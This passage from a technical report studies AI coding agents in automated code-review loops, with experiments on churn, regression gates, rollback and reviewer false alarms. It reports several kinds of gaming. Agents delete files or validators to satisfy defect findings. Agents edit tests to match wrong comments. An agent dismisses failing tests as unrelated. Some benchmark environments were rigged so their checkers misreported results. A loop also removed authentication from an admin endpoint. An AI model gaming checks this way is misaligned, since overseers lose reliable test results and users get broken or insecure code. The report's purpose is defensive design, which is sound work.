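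Telling the agent where to work may help more than blocking it elsewhere. *Toward Bounding Coding-Agent Autonomy in Software Maintenance*, a 2026 pilot study of 40 maintenance tasks, tested giving the agent information about the role of each relevant file or other part of the project. Unnecessary edits fell from 56 to 22, and missed required edits fell from 62 to 34. Acceptable patches, which had to be free of blocking defects and signs of a likely regression, rose from 9 to 18. A cap on edits can reduce unnecessary ones but doesn't help the agent find the necessary ones. However, the pilot was small, and its tasks did not start from review comments.

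### A check for deleted features

The deletion check in Wynter's experiment is the closest thing to a measured edit limit in a review loop. Agents had to repair 25 pull requests with planted defects, such as a database module that imported code from a web page. The defect was often in a file that the pull request had added, so an agent could remove the defect by deleting the file. This technically satisfied an instruction to fix any problem the pull request had introduced, but it also removed the feature.

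When the deletion check was on, CodeAssure alerted the agent if it had removed a file belonging to the pull request and allowed it one more attempt. Wynter then repeated the experiment with only this check turned off. The table gives the number of runs, out of 125, in which the agent removed the feature.

| Model | No checker | Checker, deletion check off | Checker, deletion check on |
|---|---|---|---|
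| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 13 | 19 | 7 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 31 | 29 | 2 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 44 | 17 | 0 |

Without the deletion check, more accurate findings did not reliably stop agents from deleting features. Haiku deleted features more often with CodeAssure's other findings than with no checker, and Sonnet did so about as often. With the check on, deletions fell sharply for all three models, and agents usually repaired the code instead. The share of runs ending in a repair that compiled and kept the feature rose from 54% to 69% for Haiku, from 70% to 90% for Sonnet and from 85% to 93% for Fable.

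Fable's improvement could be due to chance. It stopped deleting files, but nine of its rewrites in one project didn't compile, so the check partly replaced one kind of failure with another. The check also raised the average cost of a change by 13% to 42%, partly because more runs needed a second attempt.

Nine runs still ended without the feature. In six, CodeAssure reported the deletion but the agent did not restore the file. The check missed the deletion in two others. In the last, Haiku emptied the file without deleting it, which the check did not cover.

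Agents also removed features without deleting the files that contained them. Two of the Python pull requests added a validator, code that checks incoming data, and the planted defect was an import that the project's rules prohibited. In 21 runs across the study, the agent satisfied the rule by deleting the validator and keeping the rest of the file, so nothing checked the data any more. The deletion check was on in eight of those runs.

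Wynter suggests extending the check to functions and validators. That would catch these cases but not the guard in the shop, which was only part of a function. Catching the guard would require checking every deleted line, which would also flag useful deletions, including the dead code that Sonnet correctly removed from Ansible. The pipeline would still need a way to tell whether anything depended on the deleted lines.

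## What happens over repeated rounds, and how is churn detected?

A review loop can undo a correct change it made in an earlier round. In August 2026, Contrast Security's *Too Many Cooks* described a loop in which an author agent wrote code, six reviewer agents with different instructions commented on it, and the author agent revised it after each review. The loop added authentication to an administrative endpoint, a server address through which administrators could delete database records, in one round and removed it in the next.

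| Stage | What happened | Endpoint protected? |
|---|---|---|
| Draft | The endpoint works, but has no authentication or role check | No |
| First review | The reviewers report the missing protection | No |
| First revision | The fixer adds a login check, an administrator flag on user accounts and a role check | Yes |
| Second review | Five reviewers are satisfied; the product reviewer objects that the specification doesn't ask for authentication | Yes |
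| Second revision | The fixer removes the authentication | No |

The product reviewer had been told to report anything that went beyond the specification, and the specification did not mention authentication. Its comment was literally accurate, but acting on it let anyone on the network delete records.

The pipeline gave the fixer all the findings in one list, with no instructions for handling conflicts between them. The product objection had the same "high" severity as a security finding, and deleting the disputed code closed the objection. Contrast argues that security will usually lose such conflicts because security findings tend to require more code and product findings less. This is plausible, but one run isn't enough to establish it.

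The pipeline also kept no record of earlier rounds, so the fixer had no way to know that the authentication was there because a previous review had demanded it. The reviewers who had asked for it were now satisfied, so they reported no findings about it. The loop then reached its set number of rounds and ended on an edit that no reviewer had seen. Another round would probably have brought back the original complaint.

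Comparing the first draft with the final code would miss this regression, because the endpoint was unprotected in both. The evidence is a single run reported by Contrast, which sells security software. Contrast doesn't name the models or say how many other runs went well, so the case shows that the failure can happen but not how often.

### Extra rounds on broken code

Another round can help more when the code is actually broken. In one BOBA-Bench experiment, Cuadron and Gupta sent their "verification failed" message only after real failures. They allowed one repair round, in a new conversation, after each failure except one on the last request in a chain.

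Compared with no feedback, this raised the share of completed chains by 1 to 22 percentage points across ten models. It also raised the share of chains in which a passing test broke at some point, by 3 to 9 points. Seven of the ten gains in completion were clearly distinguishable from chance, but only four of the ten increases in breakage were. A model can complete more chains and also break passing tests in more chains because completion depends only on the final code, and a later repair can fix what an earlier one broke.

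Cuadron and Gupta also tested whether repeating the message helped. In this version, the agent stayed in its original conversation and received the same bare rejection after every failed repair, up to eight times. The table gives the cumulative share of failures repaired.

| Repair rounds | GPT-5.6 Sol | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.0% | 31.1% |
| 2 | 38.1% | 42.3% |
| 3 | 44.3% | 48.2% |
| 4 | 47.6% | 52.6% |
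| 8 | 53.9% | 58.7% |
| 1, with the failing tests named | 46.4% | 46.8% |

After the fourth round, no single round added more than 2.3 points. Naming the failing tests once helped about as much as three rejections that gave no details. GPT-5.6 Sol typically used about 17 model calls on a failure it repaired and 78 on one it never repaired, so a long loop probably uses most of its model calls on failures the agent won't fix.

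Repetition helped even less in new conversations. Claude Opus 5.5 repaired 44.5% of its failures in one round when told which tests failed, but only 28.8% after four bare rejections. For GPT-6.1 Sol, the figures were 37.1% and 14.4%.

Agents broke passing tests more often when they were told which tests were failing, because they changed more code. This happened in about 12% of these rounds, compared with 5–7% after one bare rejection. But the agents also repaired far more failures. For each round in which it broke something, Opus 5.5 repaired 3.7 failures when it knew the failing tests and 2.3 when it did not. The difference was smaller for GPT-6.1 Sol, which repaired 2.9 and 2.6.

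*Unlocking LLM Code Correction with Iterative Feedback Loops* (2026) also found that specific feedback helps. Four models solved more of 32 difficult problems when they could revise their programs using error messages and details of failed tests. The study selected problems that models usually failed, so the revisions had few working programs to break.

### Extra rounds on working code

Gao, Yang and Yang (*Looping Is Not Reliability*, 2026) tested what happens when a loop continues after the code is already correct. They had Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, revise each of 30 faulty Python functions three times, even if an earlier revision had succeeded. In one condition, the model saw current test results before each revision, including details of any failures. This condition produced 150 sequences, five for each function.

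| After revision | Correct now | Correct at some point |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 123 (82.0%) | 123 (82.0%) |
| 2 | 101 (67.3%) | 127 (84.7%) |
| 3 | 104 (69.3%) | 128 (85.3%) |

The second revision fixed 4 of the 27 programs that were still wrong and broke 26 of the 123 that were correct. In the earlier formula for the net effect of a review pass, this puts the fix rate f at about 15% and the break rate r at about 21%. At those rates, another revision does net harm when more than 41% of programs are already correct, and here 82% were. Counting only whether the model had ever found a correct answer would have made the extra rounds look helpful.

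When the same model was told only whether its program had passed, correctness stayed at 70–72% throughout. Some of the losses may also have come from the scoring. In a follow-up experiment that started from working programs, the researchers counted five as broken when the model had current test details. In all five cases, they did so because the model had replied that the work was done without returning any code.

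Outdated feedback was more damaging. In the same follow-up, a larger Qwen model broke 4 of 135 working programs when given current test results and 34 when given a failure report from an earlier, faulty version. It broke 17 when given irrelevant text of the same length, so perhaps half of the damage came from giving the model something to react to. In one task, the smaller model was given a program that correctly shifted letters by 4 places and a report on an old version that shifted them by 12. In all five runs, it changed the shift back to 12. A review loop creates the same risk if a fixer applies comments written about an earlier version of the code.

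Studies of security over repeated rounds differ on the overall effect, but they find that most of the improvement comes in the early rounds. In *Secure Code Generation at Scale with Reflexion* (2025), five models reviewed and revised their own code, and the share of secure programs rose from 70.7% to 79.4% over three rounds. Most of the gain came in the first one or two, and later rounds sometimes undid earlier repairs. *Security Degradation in Iterative AI Code Generation* (2025) followed programs for ten rounds. With prompts that asked for better security, 27% of rounds brought a net improvement, mostly among the first three, but new and subtler vulnerabilities in later rounds often cancelled out the gains.

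*SCAFFOLD-CEGIS* (Chen, Bian and colleagues, 2026) also ran ten-round sequences, asking GPT-4o for new features, more speed, better security or vaguely defined improvements. A security scanner found more vulnerabilities at the end than at the start in 43.7% of 96 sequences. The prompts were requests for changes rather than review comments, so some of the vulnerabilities may have come with new features.

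Repeated rounds can also make code harder to maintain without breaking it. In *You can just choose how many bugs you want now*, Nolan Lawson describes telling an agent to review the code, fix all but the minor issues and repeat. He finds that this can work but tends to produce "epicycles", after the extra circles that ancient astronomers added to planets' orbits to correct their predictions. The agent adds a special case for each bug and rarely finds a simpler design that would make them unnecessary. This is one programmer's impression, and he gives no measurements.

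*Your Wish Is My Commit* tested agents over ten turns, although it repeatedly asked them to tidy code instead of giving them review findings. Most of the improvement in code quality came in the first turn, but the agents kept adding code. On small programs, Claude Opus 4.8 added an average of 42 named elements, such as functions, and deleted about seven.

### Four signs of churn

Churn consists of edits across review rounds that rewrite or undo earlier edits without improving the result. To detect it, a pipeline needs to save the code and the findings after every round. It can then look for four signs in round k:

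- **Lost tests:** tests that passed after round k−1 and fail after round k.
- **Undone edits:** the share of edited lines that reverse an earlier round, either by deleting lines it added or by restoring lines it deleted.
- **Returned files:** files that changed in an earlier round and are now identical to an older version.
- **Recurring or contradictory findings:** comments that repeat an earlier finding or object to the fix for one.

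The table applies these signs to the Contrast case. Contrast did not publish the code, so the middle column is a judgement based on Contrast's description.

| Sign | In the Contrast case | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Lost tests | Visible after the second revision, if a test tries to delete records without logging in | Behaviour that no test checks |
| Undone edits | Probably most of the second revision | A reversal written in different words |
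| Returned files | Visible if the fixer restored a whole file exactly | A file with even one unrelated change |
| Contradictory findings | Visible after the second review, before the fixer removes anything | Conflicts described as separate issues |

Cuadron and Gupta used lost tests to measure breakage. *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) measured restored lines in 121 runs of a different kind of loop, where models repeatedly modify programs to raise a score. In the median run, about 30% of added lines were identical to lines deleted earlier in the same program's ancestry, typically about five steps before. This share rose over time in 118 of the 121 runs. Exact matching can count coincidences, such as two unrelated uses of `return None`.

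Pelleriti and colleagues counted only added lines, so their measure could have missed the Contrast case, where the harmful edit mainly deleted code. *Your Wish Is My Commit* counts code elements that an agent adds and later removes. On the small programs, the average ranged from 1.5 per program for GPT-5.5 to 13 for GPT-5.4. It also counts elements that disappear and then return, which is similar to the returned-file measure but applies to parts of a file. These were rarer, at 1.32 per program for GPT-5.4-mini and 0.02 for the two Claude models.

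None of these studies measures contradictions between reviewer agents. The nearest measure of recurring findings is Lin and colleagues' count of repeated CodeRabbit comments. A review pipeline could find possible contradictions by recording which lines the fixer wrote in response to a comment and flagging later comments on those lines. *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?* (2026) keeps similar records by replaying an agent's edits and noting which step last wrote each line. This check would have flagged the product reviewer's objection to the authentication, but it would also flag a useful comment about a bug in the new authentication code, so someone would still need to compare the two findings.

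Saving one version per round also misses edits that a fixer makes and reverses within the round. *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (2026) rebuilt the files after every edit and tracked undo commands to detect when an agent found a fix and then withdrew it.

The amount of churn is a poor measure of damage. Chen and colleagues found only weak correlations, from 0.07 to 0.16, between the amount of code changed and the rise in vulnerabilities. Undoing an edit can also be correct. If an agent changed code in the first round because of a false alarm, it should reverse that change in the second, which raises the measure of undone edits.

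Comparisons of churn also depend on how researchers define it. *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (2026) describes two studies of what happens after agents submit pull requests. One counted later commits to each pull request's most-changed file and found that several agents had less churn than people. The other looked for confirmed bug fixes within 30 days and found that agents' pull requests were more likely than people's to need one. A team therefore can't apply a threshold for one measure to another.

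### When to stop, roll back or ask a person

The simplest stopping rule is a limit on rounds. *Multi-agent Autoformalization of Tensor Network Theory* (2026) describes agents that write machine-checked mathematical proofs. Their review cycles usually settle in two or three rounds, and a loop that answers comments on proposed changes stops after at most five. In *Another Turn, Better Output?* (2025), models that hadn't found a correct program within three or four turns were unlikely to find one through further vague requests. This finding and the results from BOBA-Bench support a limit of about three or four rounds.

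The pipeline has to enforce the limit. In *Your Wish Is My Commit*, Claude Opus 4.8 was the quickest to stop editing the small programs, at about the third turn on average. When the requests continued, it started editing again and changed almost seven times as many lines as the original code had.

A limit can also stop the loop too early. *Self-Refining Topology Optimization via an LLM-Based Multi-Agent Framework* (2026) reports a case in which a reviewer's mistaken suggestion introduced a new error. The program failed to run, and the next round corrected the error. If the limit had fallen between those rounds, the pipeline would have kept the broken version. The Contrast loop also had a limit, and it ended on the wrong version of the code.

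Another rule is to continue until the reviewers have no complaints. Qiu and Gill use a strict version, in which the loop ends only if the reviewer finds no flaws on its first attempt and a critic immediately agrees. Any disagreement leads to another edit.

False alarms add rounds under this kind of rule, especially with a large panel. If six reviewers judged correct code independently, each with Claude Opus 5.5's false-alarm rate of 7.8%, they would all approve it only 61% of the time (0.922^6). With GPT-6 Astra's rate of 58.4%, they would all approve it about 0.5% of the time. Reviewers built on the same model would probably share many mistakes and agree more often, but a loop could still run for many rounds after the code was correct.

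Waiting for the number of findings to fall is unreliable too. *Specification-first convergence with an AI coding agent* (2026) reports 17 rounds of checking a large codebase against its specification. The first seven led to 10, 12, 9, 21, 2, 7 and 8 corrections. A rule to stop after any round with fewer than three corrections would have ended the loop at the fifth round and missed the 15 corrections from the next two.

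A rollback rule protects working code without predicting when the loop should end. The pipeline saves the last version that passed its checks and returns to it if an edit fails them. Gao and colleagues tested a rollback rule that also discarded feedback about older versions. Of 135 programs that worked at the start, the ordinary loop broke 13 and the protected loop broke none. Of 135 programs that were faulty at the start, the ordinary loop repaired 100 and the protected loop repaired 93.

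The protected loop finished with 228 working programs and the ordinary loop with 222. But the protected loop declared its work complete less readily, and it produced fewer programs that were both correct and accepted as finished (211 against 219). All 13 breaks came from three functions, so the benefit could be due to chance. A separate test on bugs from real projects produced too few completed repairs to show whether the protection helps.

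Chen and colleagues' gate rejects an edit if it fails the tests, adds scanner-detectable vulnerabilities, exceeds a size limit or removes protected security code. The fixer can try again, but if it runs out of attempts, the pipeline keeps the previous version. In a test with GPT-5-Nano, an AI reviewer found that hidden security weaknesses had increased in 12.5% of sequences without the gate and 2.1% with the full system. However, the full system rejected about 39% of attempted edits and completed only 77% of the requested changes.

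This gate updates its list of protected code every round. In the Contrast case, it could have added the authentication to the list after the first revision and then blocked the fixer from deleting it, but only if it had recognised the new code as a security check. The gate looks for names beginning with "auth" or "validate", among others, but Contrast's fixer called its check `requireAdmin`. The gate's other method, which looks for checks between user input and a sensitive operation, might have found it.

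Each sign of churn calls for a different response, though nobody appears to have tested these triggers in a review loop. A lost test is a good reason to roll back and try again, unless the change in behaviour was requested. A file that returns to an earlier state is a reason to pause, because the fixer may be about to repeat the same edits. A high share of undone edits is a reason to compare the two versions, since the reversal may be correct.

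Contradictory findings need a decision before the fixer edits anything. Rolling back Contrast's second revision would have restored the authentication but left the product reviewer's objection open, so the next round could have removed the authentication again. Contrast recommends giving security findings priority and bringing in a person if reviewers still disagree after two or three rounds. Here the conflict was already visible after the second review, and a person would only have had to decide whether to restrict the endpoint to administrators. Recording that decision in the specification would have removed the basis for the product reviewer's objection.

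Contrast also tried reviewing specifications before any code existed. Four reviewer agents found problems in all four specifications with deliberate flaws. They also reported problems in both specifications meant to be secure, and Contrast judged those findings correct, so the experiment had no clean specification on which to measure false alarms.

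## Do regression tests catch the damage?

A pipeline can roll back a bad fix only if it has some way to recognise one. The usual way is to compare test results before and after the fix:

1. Run every test on the code as it enters the review round, and record which ones pass.
2. Let the fixer edit the code.
3. Run the same tests again.
4. Reject the edit if any test that passed in step 1 now fails.

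The first run uses the author agent's draft and records which tests were already failing, so the gate doesn't attribute those failures to the fixer.

Team Atlanta's *Patching Vulnerabilities with Coding Agents in 2026* describes a working pipeline that checks security fixes by applying each patch, compiling the program, running the project's existing tests and replaying the input that caused the crash. If any step fails, the agent receives the error output and tries again. Such checks can be fast and cheap. In BOBA-Bench, whose projects are often small, the median check took 16–17 seconds, and Cuadron and Gupta put the computing cost at about a tenth of a cent, excluding the cost of writing the tests.

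The gate would have stopped some of the damage described so far. It would have rejected 17 of Codex CLI's 20 rewrites in Xu and Wu's experiment, and the qutebrowser edit that Sonnet submitted after dismissing a failing test. The gate can also reject a harmless edit, because some tests fail at random. Of the 4,787 failed requests that Cuadron and Gupta examined, 60 included a failing test that passed when they reran it. A gate should therefore rerun a failed test before rejecting an edit.

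The gate needs to run the whole suite, even after a small edit. *From Empirical Evaluation to Context-Aware Enhancement* (Ho, Le-Cong and colleagues, 2025) describes "remote" regressions, where an edit to one part of a program breaks an unedited part. In a Java library called overthere, a developer changed one method so that it escaped percent signs itself. A second method still caused the rest of the program to escape them, so the program escaped them twice. Tests of the edited method alone could all have passed.

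An edit that the gate rejects is useful information for the next attempt. Ho and colleagues had models try to repair 200 real regressions. The best setup repaired 39 when the prompt included the change that had caused the regression, 1.6 times as many as the best setup without it. Their strongest model was GPT-4o, so current models would probably repair more. Developers often have to search a project's history for the change that caused a regression, but a review pipeline already has it.

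### Behaviour that no test covers

Existing tests often miss the behaviour that a fix gets wrong. Le, Shi and Xing (2026), in *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks*, measured this with 112 past security bugs from 84 projects written in C/C++, Go and Rust. Each bug came with an input that triggered it, the project's existing tests, and the new tests that the maintainers had added with the real fix. The agents never saw the new tests.

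| Model | Stopped the crash | Passed the existing tests | Passed the maintainers' new tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.0 | 77.7% | 97.3% | 43.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 84.8% | 94.6% | 48.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 90.2% | 94.6% | 60.7% |

Opus 4.7 stopped the crash in 101 cases, but 33 of those patches (32.7%) failed the maintainers' tests. Only six of its 112 patches failed the existing tests, so at least 27 of those 33 would have passed a check that required only that the crash stop and the existing tests pass. Sonnet 4.0 had the highest pass rate on the existing tests and the lowest on the maintainers' tests, so the existing tests didn't show which model was better either.

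One of the bugs was in PHP's `range()` function, which returns the values between two endpoints. It crashed when one endpoint was a decimal number and the other an array. The maintainers corrected the condition that decides whether to treat the endpoints as text or as numbers. Le and colleagues compare this fix with a more defensive patch that raises an error unless both endpoints are text. Both patches stop the crash and pass PHP's existing tests, but the defensive one also rejects `range(9.9, '0')`, which PHP should accept by converting the text '0' to a number. Only the test the maintainers added with their fix covers that call.

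The 32.7% is not a regression rate, because a patch can fail a maintainers' test either by breaking something or by leaving the repair unfinished. Yu, Shi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Patch Validation in Automated Vulnerability Repair* that such tests also reflect where the root cause lies and which way of fixing it is best. The agents in this study were also repairing real bugs, whereas a fixer acting on a false alarm starts from working code. Still, the result shows how much a project's existing tests can miss, at least around security bugs.

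Checking only that the crash has stopped is even weaker. *PatchBench* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol passed 97.3% of the 300 tasks in SEC-bench, a set of security bugs in C and C++, but warns that a patch can pass SEC-bench's single crash input while breaking normal use of the program.

Testing only the new work is not enough either. In 38.5% of first failures in BOBA-Bench chains, the new request's tests all passed and only earlier behaviour broke. Agents that broke earlier behaviour had usually built it themselves a few requests before, and the tests for it were hidden from them.

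Cuadron and Gupta describe one such case in cleo, a Python library for command-line programs. GPT-5.6 Sol had added three decorators, markers written above a function, and each registered the function as a command. The next request was for decorators that could be stacked on one function. In a new conversation, the agent saw that the decorators were recent and concluded, "There was no earlier decorator contract to preserve". It rewrote two of them so that they no longer registered anything when used alone. All 41 application tests it could see passed, but two hidden tests from the previous request failed. Four other models failed the same two tests.

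A before-and-after gate would have accepted this edit too, because no visible test used those decorators alone. It would have rejected the edit if the agent had saved such a test when it built the feature. The author agent should therefore add tests for its new behaviour before the first review, while the draft still works as intended.

### Tests that share the agent's mistake

An agent that misunderstands a request can repeat the misunderstanding in its tests. If it believes that "above 3" includes 3, it will write both the code and the test that way, and the test will pass.

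Cuadron and Gupta measured how well a passing local test run predicted success on the hidden tests, using 55,487 requests that ten models had submitted as finished. The agents ran tests before 97% of these submissions. When the run passed, 8.3% of submissions still failed the hidden tests, compared with 8.6% of all submissions. About 59% of the failures came after a passing run. These figures imply a failure rate of about 9% without a passing run, so a passing run was associated with a drop of less than one percentage point.

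The project's own tests were no better at distinguishing successful submissions from failed ones. In a sample of 600 requests from earlier runs, agents had run the project's test suite before 85% of the failed submissions and 80% of the successful ones. The last test run had passed in 78% of the failed cases and 73% of the successful ones. Neither difference was clearly distinguishable from chance.

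These figures concern whether new work is correct, while the gate only checks whether existing behaviour has changed, which is easier. An agent's test can be poor at revealing its own mistakes and still be a useful record of what a correct draft did. For example, if the draft correctly implements "above 3" and has a test for it, that test will fail if a fixer later includes 3. But if the draft and its test are both wrong, the gate will reject the correct repair.

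### Ignored failures and edited tests

Agents sometimes see the relevant failure and submit anyway. In at least 43 of the 300 failed submissions in that sample (14.3%), a test that later failed in grading was listed as failing the last time it appeared in the agent's own test output. The true number may be higher, because agents often print only a summary of their test results.

The pipeline, not the fixer, should therefore decide whether an edit has passed. In the cleo case, GPT-5.6 Sol set aside two other failures as "preexisting" and "unrelated". It may have been right, and a saved list of the tests that passed before the edit would have shown whether the failures were preexisting.

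A regression test can also miss the damage because the coding agent changes the test. Suppose a reviewer wrongly claims that ratings equal to the limit should be included, and an existing test checks that they are left out. The agent changes the code, the test fails, and the agent then edits the test to match the comment, so every test passes even though the program is now wrong.

Agents often edit tests for good reasons. In Fiber, a Go web framework, Le and colleagues saw an agent fix a bug correctly and then rewrite an existing test to cover the fix. The maintainers had changed the same test, so their version could no longer be applied to the agent's code. Such conflicts affected up to about 32% of cases in one full run of the study. The researchers also warn that an agent could change its own evaluation result by altering or deleting tests, accidentally or deliberately, but they did not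 measure how often this happens.

The gate can avoid this problem by running saved copies of the old tests instead of the files the fixer may have edited. Before grading a patch, Le and colleagues restore the test files that the maintainers changed. BOBA-Bench's grader restores all its test files before every run and counts a deleted, renamed or skipped test as a failure, so a fixer gains nothing by emptying a test file.

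The gate should also run outside the environment that the fixer can edit. While building BOBA-Bench, Cuadron and Gupta let GPT-5.6 Sol repair faulty software environments by editing their build files, and accepted a repair if the tests then behaved as required. An audit found rigged environments, including some with code that reported a passing test as failing, because the benchmark required that test to fail before the developers' change. The researchers dropped 32 environments and moved the checker to a separate container. They later scanned 26,355 runs by the agents under test and confirmed no case of an agent defeating the grader.

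Restoring old tests has a drawback because requirements change, and some tests should change with them. By the 20th request in a BOBA-Bench chain, the projects' own developers had superseded 24.5% of the tests added for earlier requests. A gate that never allowed a test to change would block such updates. In a review round, the fixer could submit the changed test as a separate proposal, and a person could decide whether the old expectation was wrong. Tests would need to change less often in review rounds than in BOBA-Bench, where every request is for new behaviour.

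### Testing the reviewer's own fix

The gate checks the fixer's edit but leaves the review comment standing, so a fixer may try again to satisfy a false alarm. Jin and Chen use tests to judge the comment itself. Their Fix-guided Verification Filter works when a reviewer has rejected a program and proposed a corrected version:

1. Take the original program and the reviewer's version.
2. Have GPT-4o write extra tests based on the task description.
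3. Run both programs on the benchmark's tests and the extra tests.
4. Use the results to keep or overturn the rejection.

| Original program | Reviewer's version | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Passes | Passes, with the same outputs on the extra inputs | Overturn the rejection, because the fix was unnecessary |
| Passes | Fails | Overturn the rejection, because the fix broke something |
| Fails | Passes | Keep the rejection |
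| Fails | Fails | Go back to the benchmark's tests alone and have the reviewer judge again with the failed tests, up to twice; if that settles nothing, keep the rejection |

For the comment about ratings equal to the limit, the reviewer would replace `>` with `>=`. A test with a rating exactly at the limit would pass on the original and fail on the reviewer's version, so the second row applies and the pipeline drops the comment before any fixer acts on it.

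Jin and Chen tested the filter with the five models from their main experiment and the full prompt, which asks for a fix. These are the average shares of correct programs that the models rejected:

| Benchmark | Without the filter | With the filter |
|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 54.8% | 16.3% |
| MBPP | 69.0% | 28.9% |
| QuixBugs | 51.0% | 24.0% |

The filter removed between half and about 70% of the false alarms, but with it most models accepted buggy programs slightly more often, by at most 2.5 percentage points. This happens when the tests miss a real bug, so the original program passes and the filter overturns a correct rejection. It happened most on QuixBugs, whose tests Jin and Chen describe as often shallow.

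A real project would probably see a smaller benefit. The benchmark's tests are meant to tell correct solutions from buggy ones, so a correct solution should pass all of them. A team with tests that thorough would have little need for a reviewer to judge whether the code works. On an ordinary pull request, the existing tests may not cover the disputed behaviour, in which case the decision would depend on model-written tests. The published results always combine the two kinds of tests, so they don't show how well the filter works with model-written tests alone.

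The remaining false alarms are a reason for caution about those extra tests. If a correct solution passes the benchmark's tests, only an extra test can make it appear to fail. Some of these false alarms probably came from extra tests that required the wrong behavior, although others may have come from reviewers that gave no usable fix.

The filter also tests only the reviewer's version of the fix. If a separate fixer writes its own edit, the pipeline still needs the before-and-after gate.

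### Asking the reviewer for a failing test

A simpler rule, which doesn't require a proposed fix, is that any comment reporting a bug must come with a test that fails on the current code. The pipeline runs the test first and, if it passes, doesn't send the comment to the fixer.

The following example is invented. It uses the correct function from earlier, which returns the ratings above a given limit:

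```python
def ratings_above(ratings, limit):
    return [r for r in ratings if r > limit]
```

A reviewer claims that the function crashes when a product has no ratings. To support the claim, it has to write a test like this one:

```python
def test_no_ratings():
    assert ratings_above([], 3) == []
```

With an empty list, the loop never runs its body and the function returns an empty list. The test passes on the current code, so the pipeline drops the comment. Without the rule, a fixer might have added a needless guard or rewritten the loop.

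Next, the reviewer claims that the function must raise an error if the limit is negative. The task description contains no such requirement, but the reviewer can still write a test for it:

```python
def test_negative_limit():
    with pytest.raises(ValueError):
        ratings_above([4, 5], -1)
```

This test passes only if the call raises a `ValueError`. The current function returns both ratings, so the test fails, as the rule requires. The comment then goes to the fixer, which adds the error. The new test now passes, and so do the old tests unless one of them uses a negative limit. Any shop page that calls the function with a limit of −1 is now broken.

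The first claim is about what the code does, and running the code settles it. The second is about what the code should do, and the reviewer has written its own answer into the test. The same thing happens with the claim about ratings equal to the limit:

| Reviewer's claim | Test it supplies | Result on the current code | Does the comment reach the fixer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crashes on an empty list | `[]` with limit 3 gives `[]` | passes | no |
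| Returns only the first match | `[4, 5]` with limit 3 gives `[4, 5]` | passes | no |
| Must reject a negative limit | `[4, 5]` with limit −1 raises an error | fails | yes |
| Must include ratings equal to the limit | `[3, 4]` with limit 3 gives `[3, 4]` | fails | yes |

Jin and Chen classified 25.8% of the mistaken explanations they sorted as added requirements or misread specifications, so perhaps a quarter of false alarms would get past this rule. The share could be higher, because a reviewer that claims there is a logic error can also write down the wrong expected result.

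A crash that a reviewer can reproduce isn't always a bug. For example, `ratings_above(None, 3)` crashes, and a reviewer could submit a test that passes only if the function returns an empty list instead. The crash is a bug only if some part of the shop can pass None to the function, which the test can't show. Copilot's warning about a missing product, described earlier, had the same weakness, since another file already handled that case.

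The rule would also block some useful comments. Missing documentation doesn't make a test fail, and memory leaks and timing-dependent faults may be hard to reproduce in a test. A pipeline would have to limit the rule to comments about wrong results and crashes, or send the other comments to a person.

When a comment comes with a failing test, somebody still has to compare the test's expected result with the task description. In the shop example, the phrase "above a given limit" in the description contradicts the claim about equal ratings, and nothing there supports an error for negative limits. This check matters most before the test joins the project's suite. After that, the before-and-after gate will reject a later edit that repairs the broken page by allowing −1 again, because the edit will fail the test for the invented requirement.

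## Does holding reviewers accountable reduce false alarms?

When a reviewer agent reports a bug that doesn't exist, usually nothing happens to it, and the same model reviews the next pull request with the same prompt. Accountability here means that wrong findings have consequences for the agent. A team can record how its findings turn out, remove it if too many are wrong, restrict what it can do, or train it with a reward that depends on the results. In one experiment on small programming problems, such a reward lowered regressions in the final code. Nobody appears to have measured whether recording, removal or restriction also lowers them.

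### Recording what each finding does

A pipeline can log each finding, the edit the fixer made in response, and the test results before and after that edit. If the fixer handles ten findings in one edit and a test then fails, the log can't show which finding was responsible. The fixer therefore needs to make a separate edit for each finding, with a test run after each one. The log then gives two measures:

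precision = correct findings ÷ all findings

regression rate = applied findings that broke something ÷ all applied findings

Suppose a reviewer posts 100 findings in a month and the fixer applies 95 of them. Six of the edits fix a bug, nine break something that worked, and 80 make no difference to any test. The reviewer has an acceptance rate of 95%, but its regression rate is 9.5%, and the code has three more bugs than it would have had without the review. (These numbers are invented.)

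Acceptance is easier to count. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, report that authors at OpenAI change their code after 52.7% of comments from the company's review agent. This rate gives some indication of how useful the comments are when people decide which ones to act on, but when an agent applies almost every comment, it mostly measures the agent's compliance. In Cuadron and Gupta's experiment, agents edited correct code after about 99% of false rejections, so a reviewer that raised only false alarms could have had a nearly perfect acceptance rate.

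A log can also make a reviewer look better than it is when the reviewer never saw the code. In *Cross-Provider Review as a Runtime Contract for Coding Agents*, Xu and Chen (2026) found that their system had once counted any review that returned a verdict as complete, even if the reviewer received only 1% of its input. Such a reviewer would raise few false alarms and catch few bugs. They later found that the system also accepted verdicts from reviewer programs that had exited with an error. Because they hadn't saved the exit status of each attempt, they couldn't tell which records were affected, so they excluded all 27 from their analysis.

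### Removing a reviewer that is wrong too often

Google set a limit of this kind for an earlier generation of automated reviewers. In 2015, Sadowski, van Gogh and colleagues, in *Tricorder*, described a Google platform that ran static analysers (programs that look for faults in code without running it) and posted their findings as comments during code review. Developers could click "Not useful" on a comment. Human reviewers could click "Please fix" to ask the author to act on it, and authors could click "Apply fix" if the analyser had proposed one. For each analyser, Google calculated

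not-useful rate = "Not useful" clicks ÷ all clicks on "Not useful", "Please fix" and "Apply fix".

An analyser with a rate of 10% or more went on probation, and its writers had to show that they were improving it. Google could immediately turn off an analyser with a rate above 25%, though it usually worked with the writers first. By late 2014, the rate for the whole platform was typically about 5%. A documentation analyser had already come off probation when a new bug sharply raised its rate. Its developer used the click logs and bug reports to find the cause, and the fix came out nine weeks after the bug.

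The 10% limit was meant for what Sadowski and colleagues call "effective false positives", which are any reports that a user chooses not to act on. The term is broader than "false alarms" because it includes correct findings that nobody wanted. The clicks missed some of these, because developers could ignore a comment without clicking anything.

Tricorder's formula wouldn't work in a pipeline where an agent applies every comment. Each applied comment would count in the reviewer's favour, so the not-useful rate would be zero however many were wrong. A team would need to replace the clicks with failed tests and findings that someone had checked and found false.

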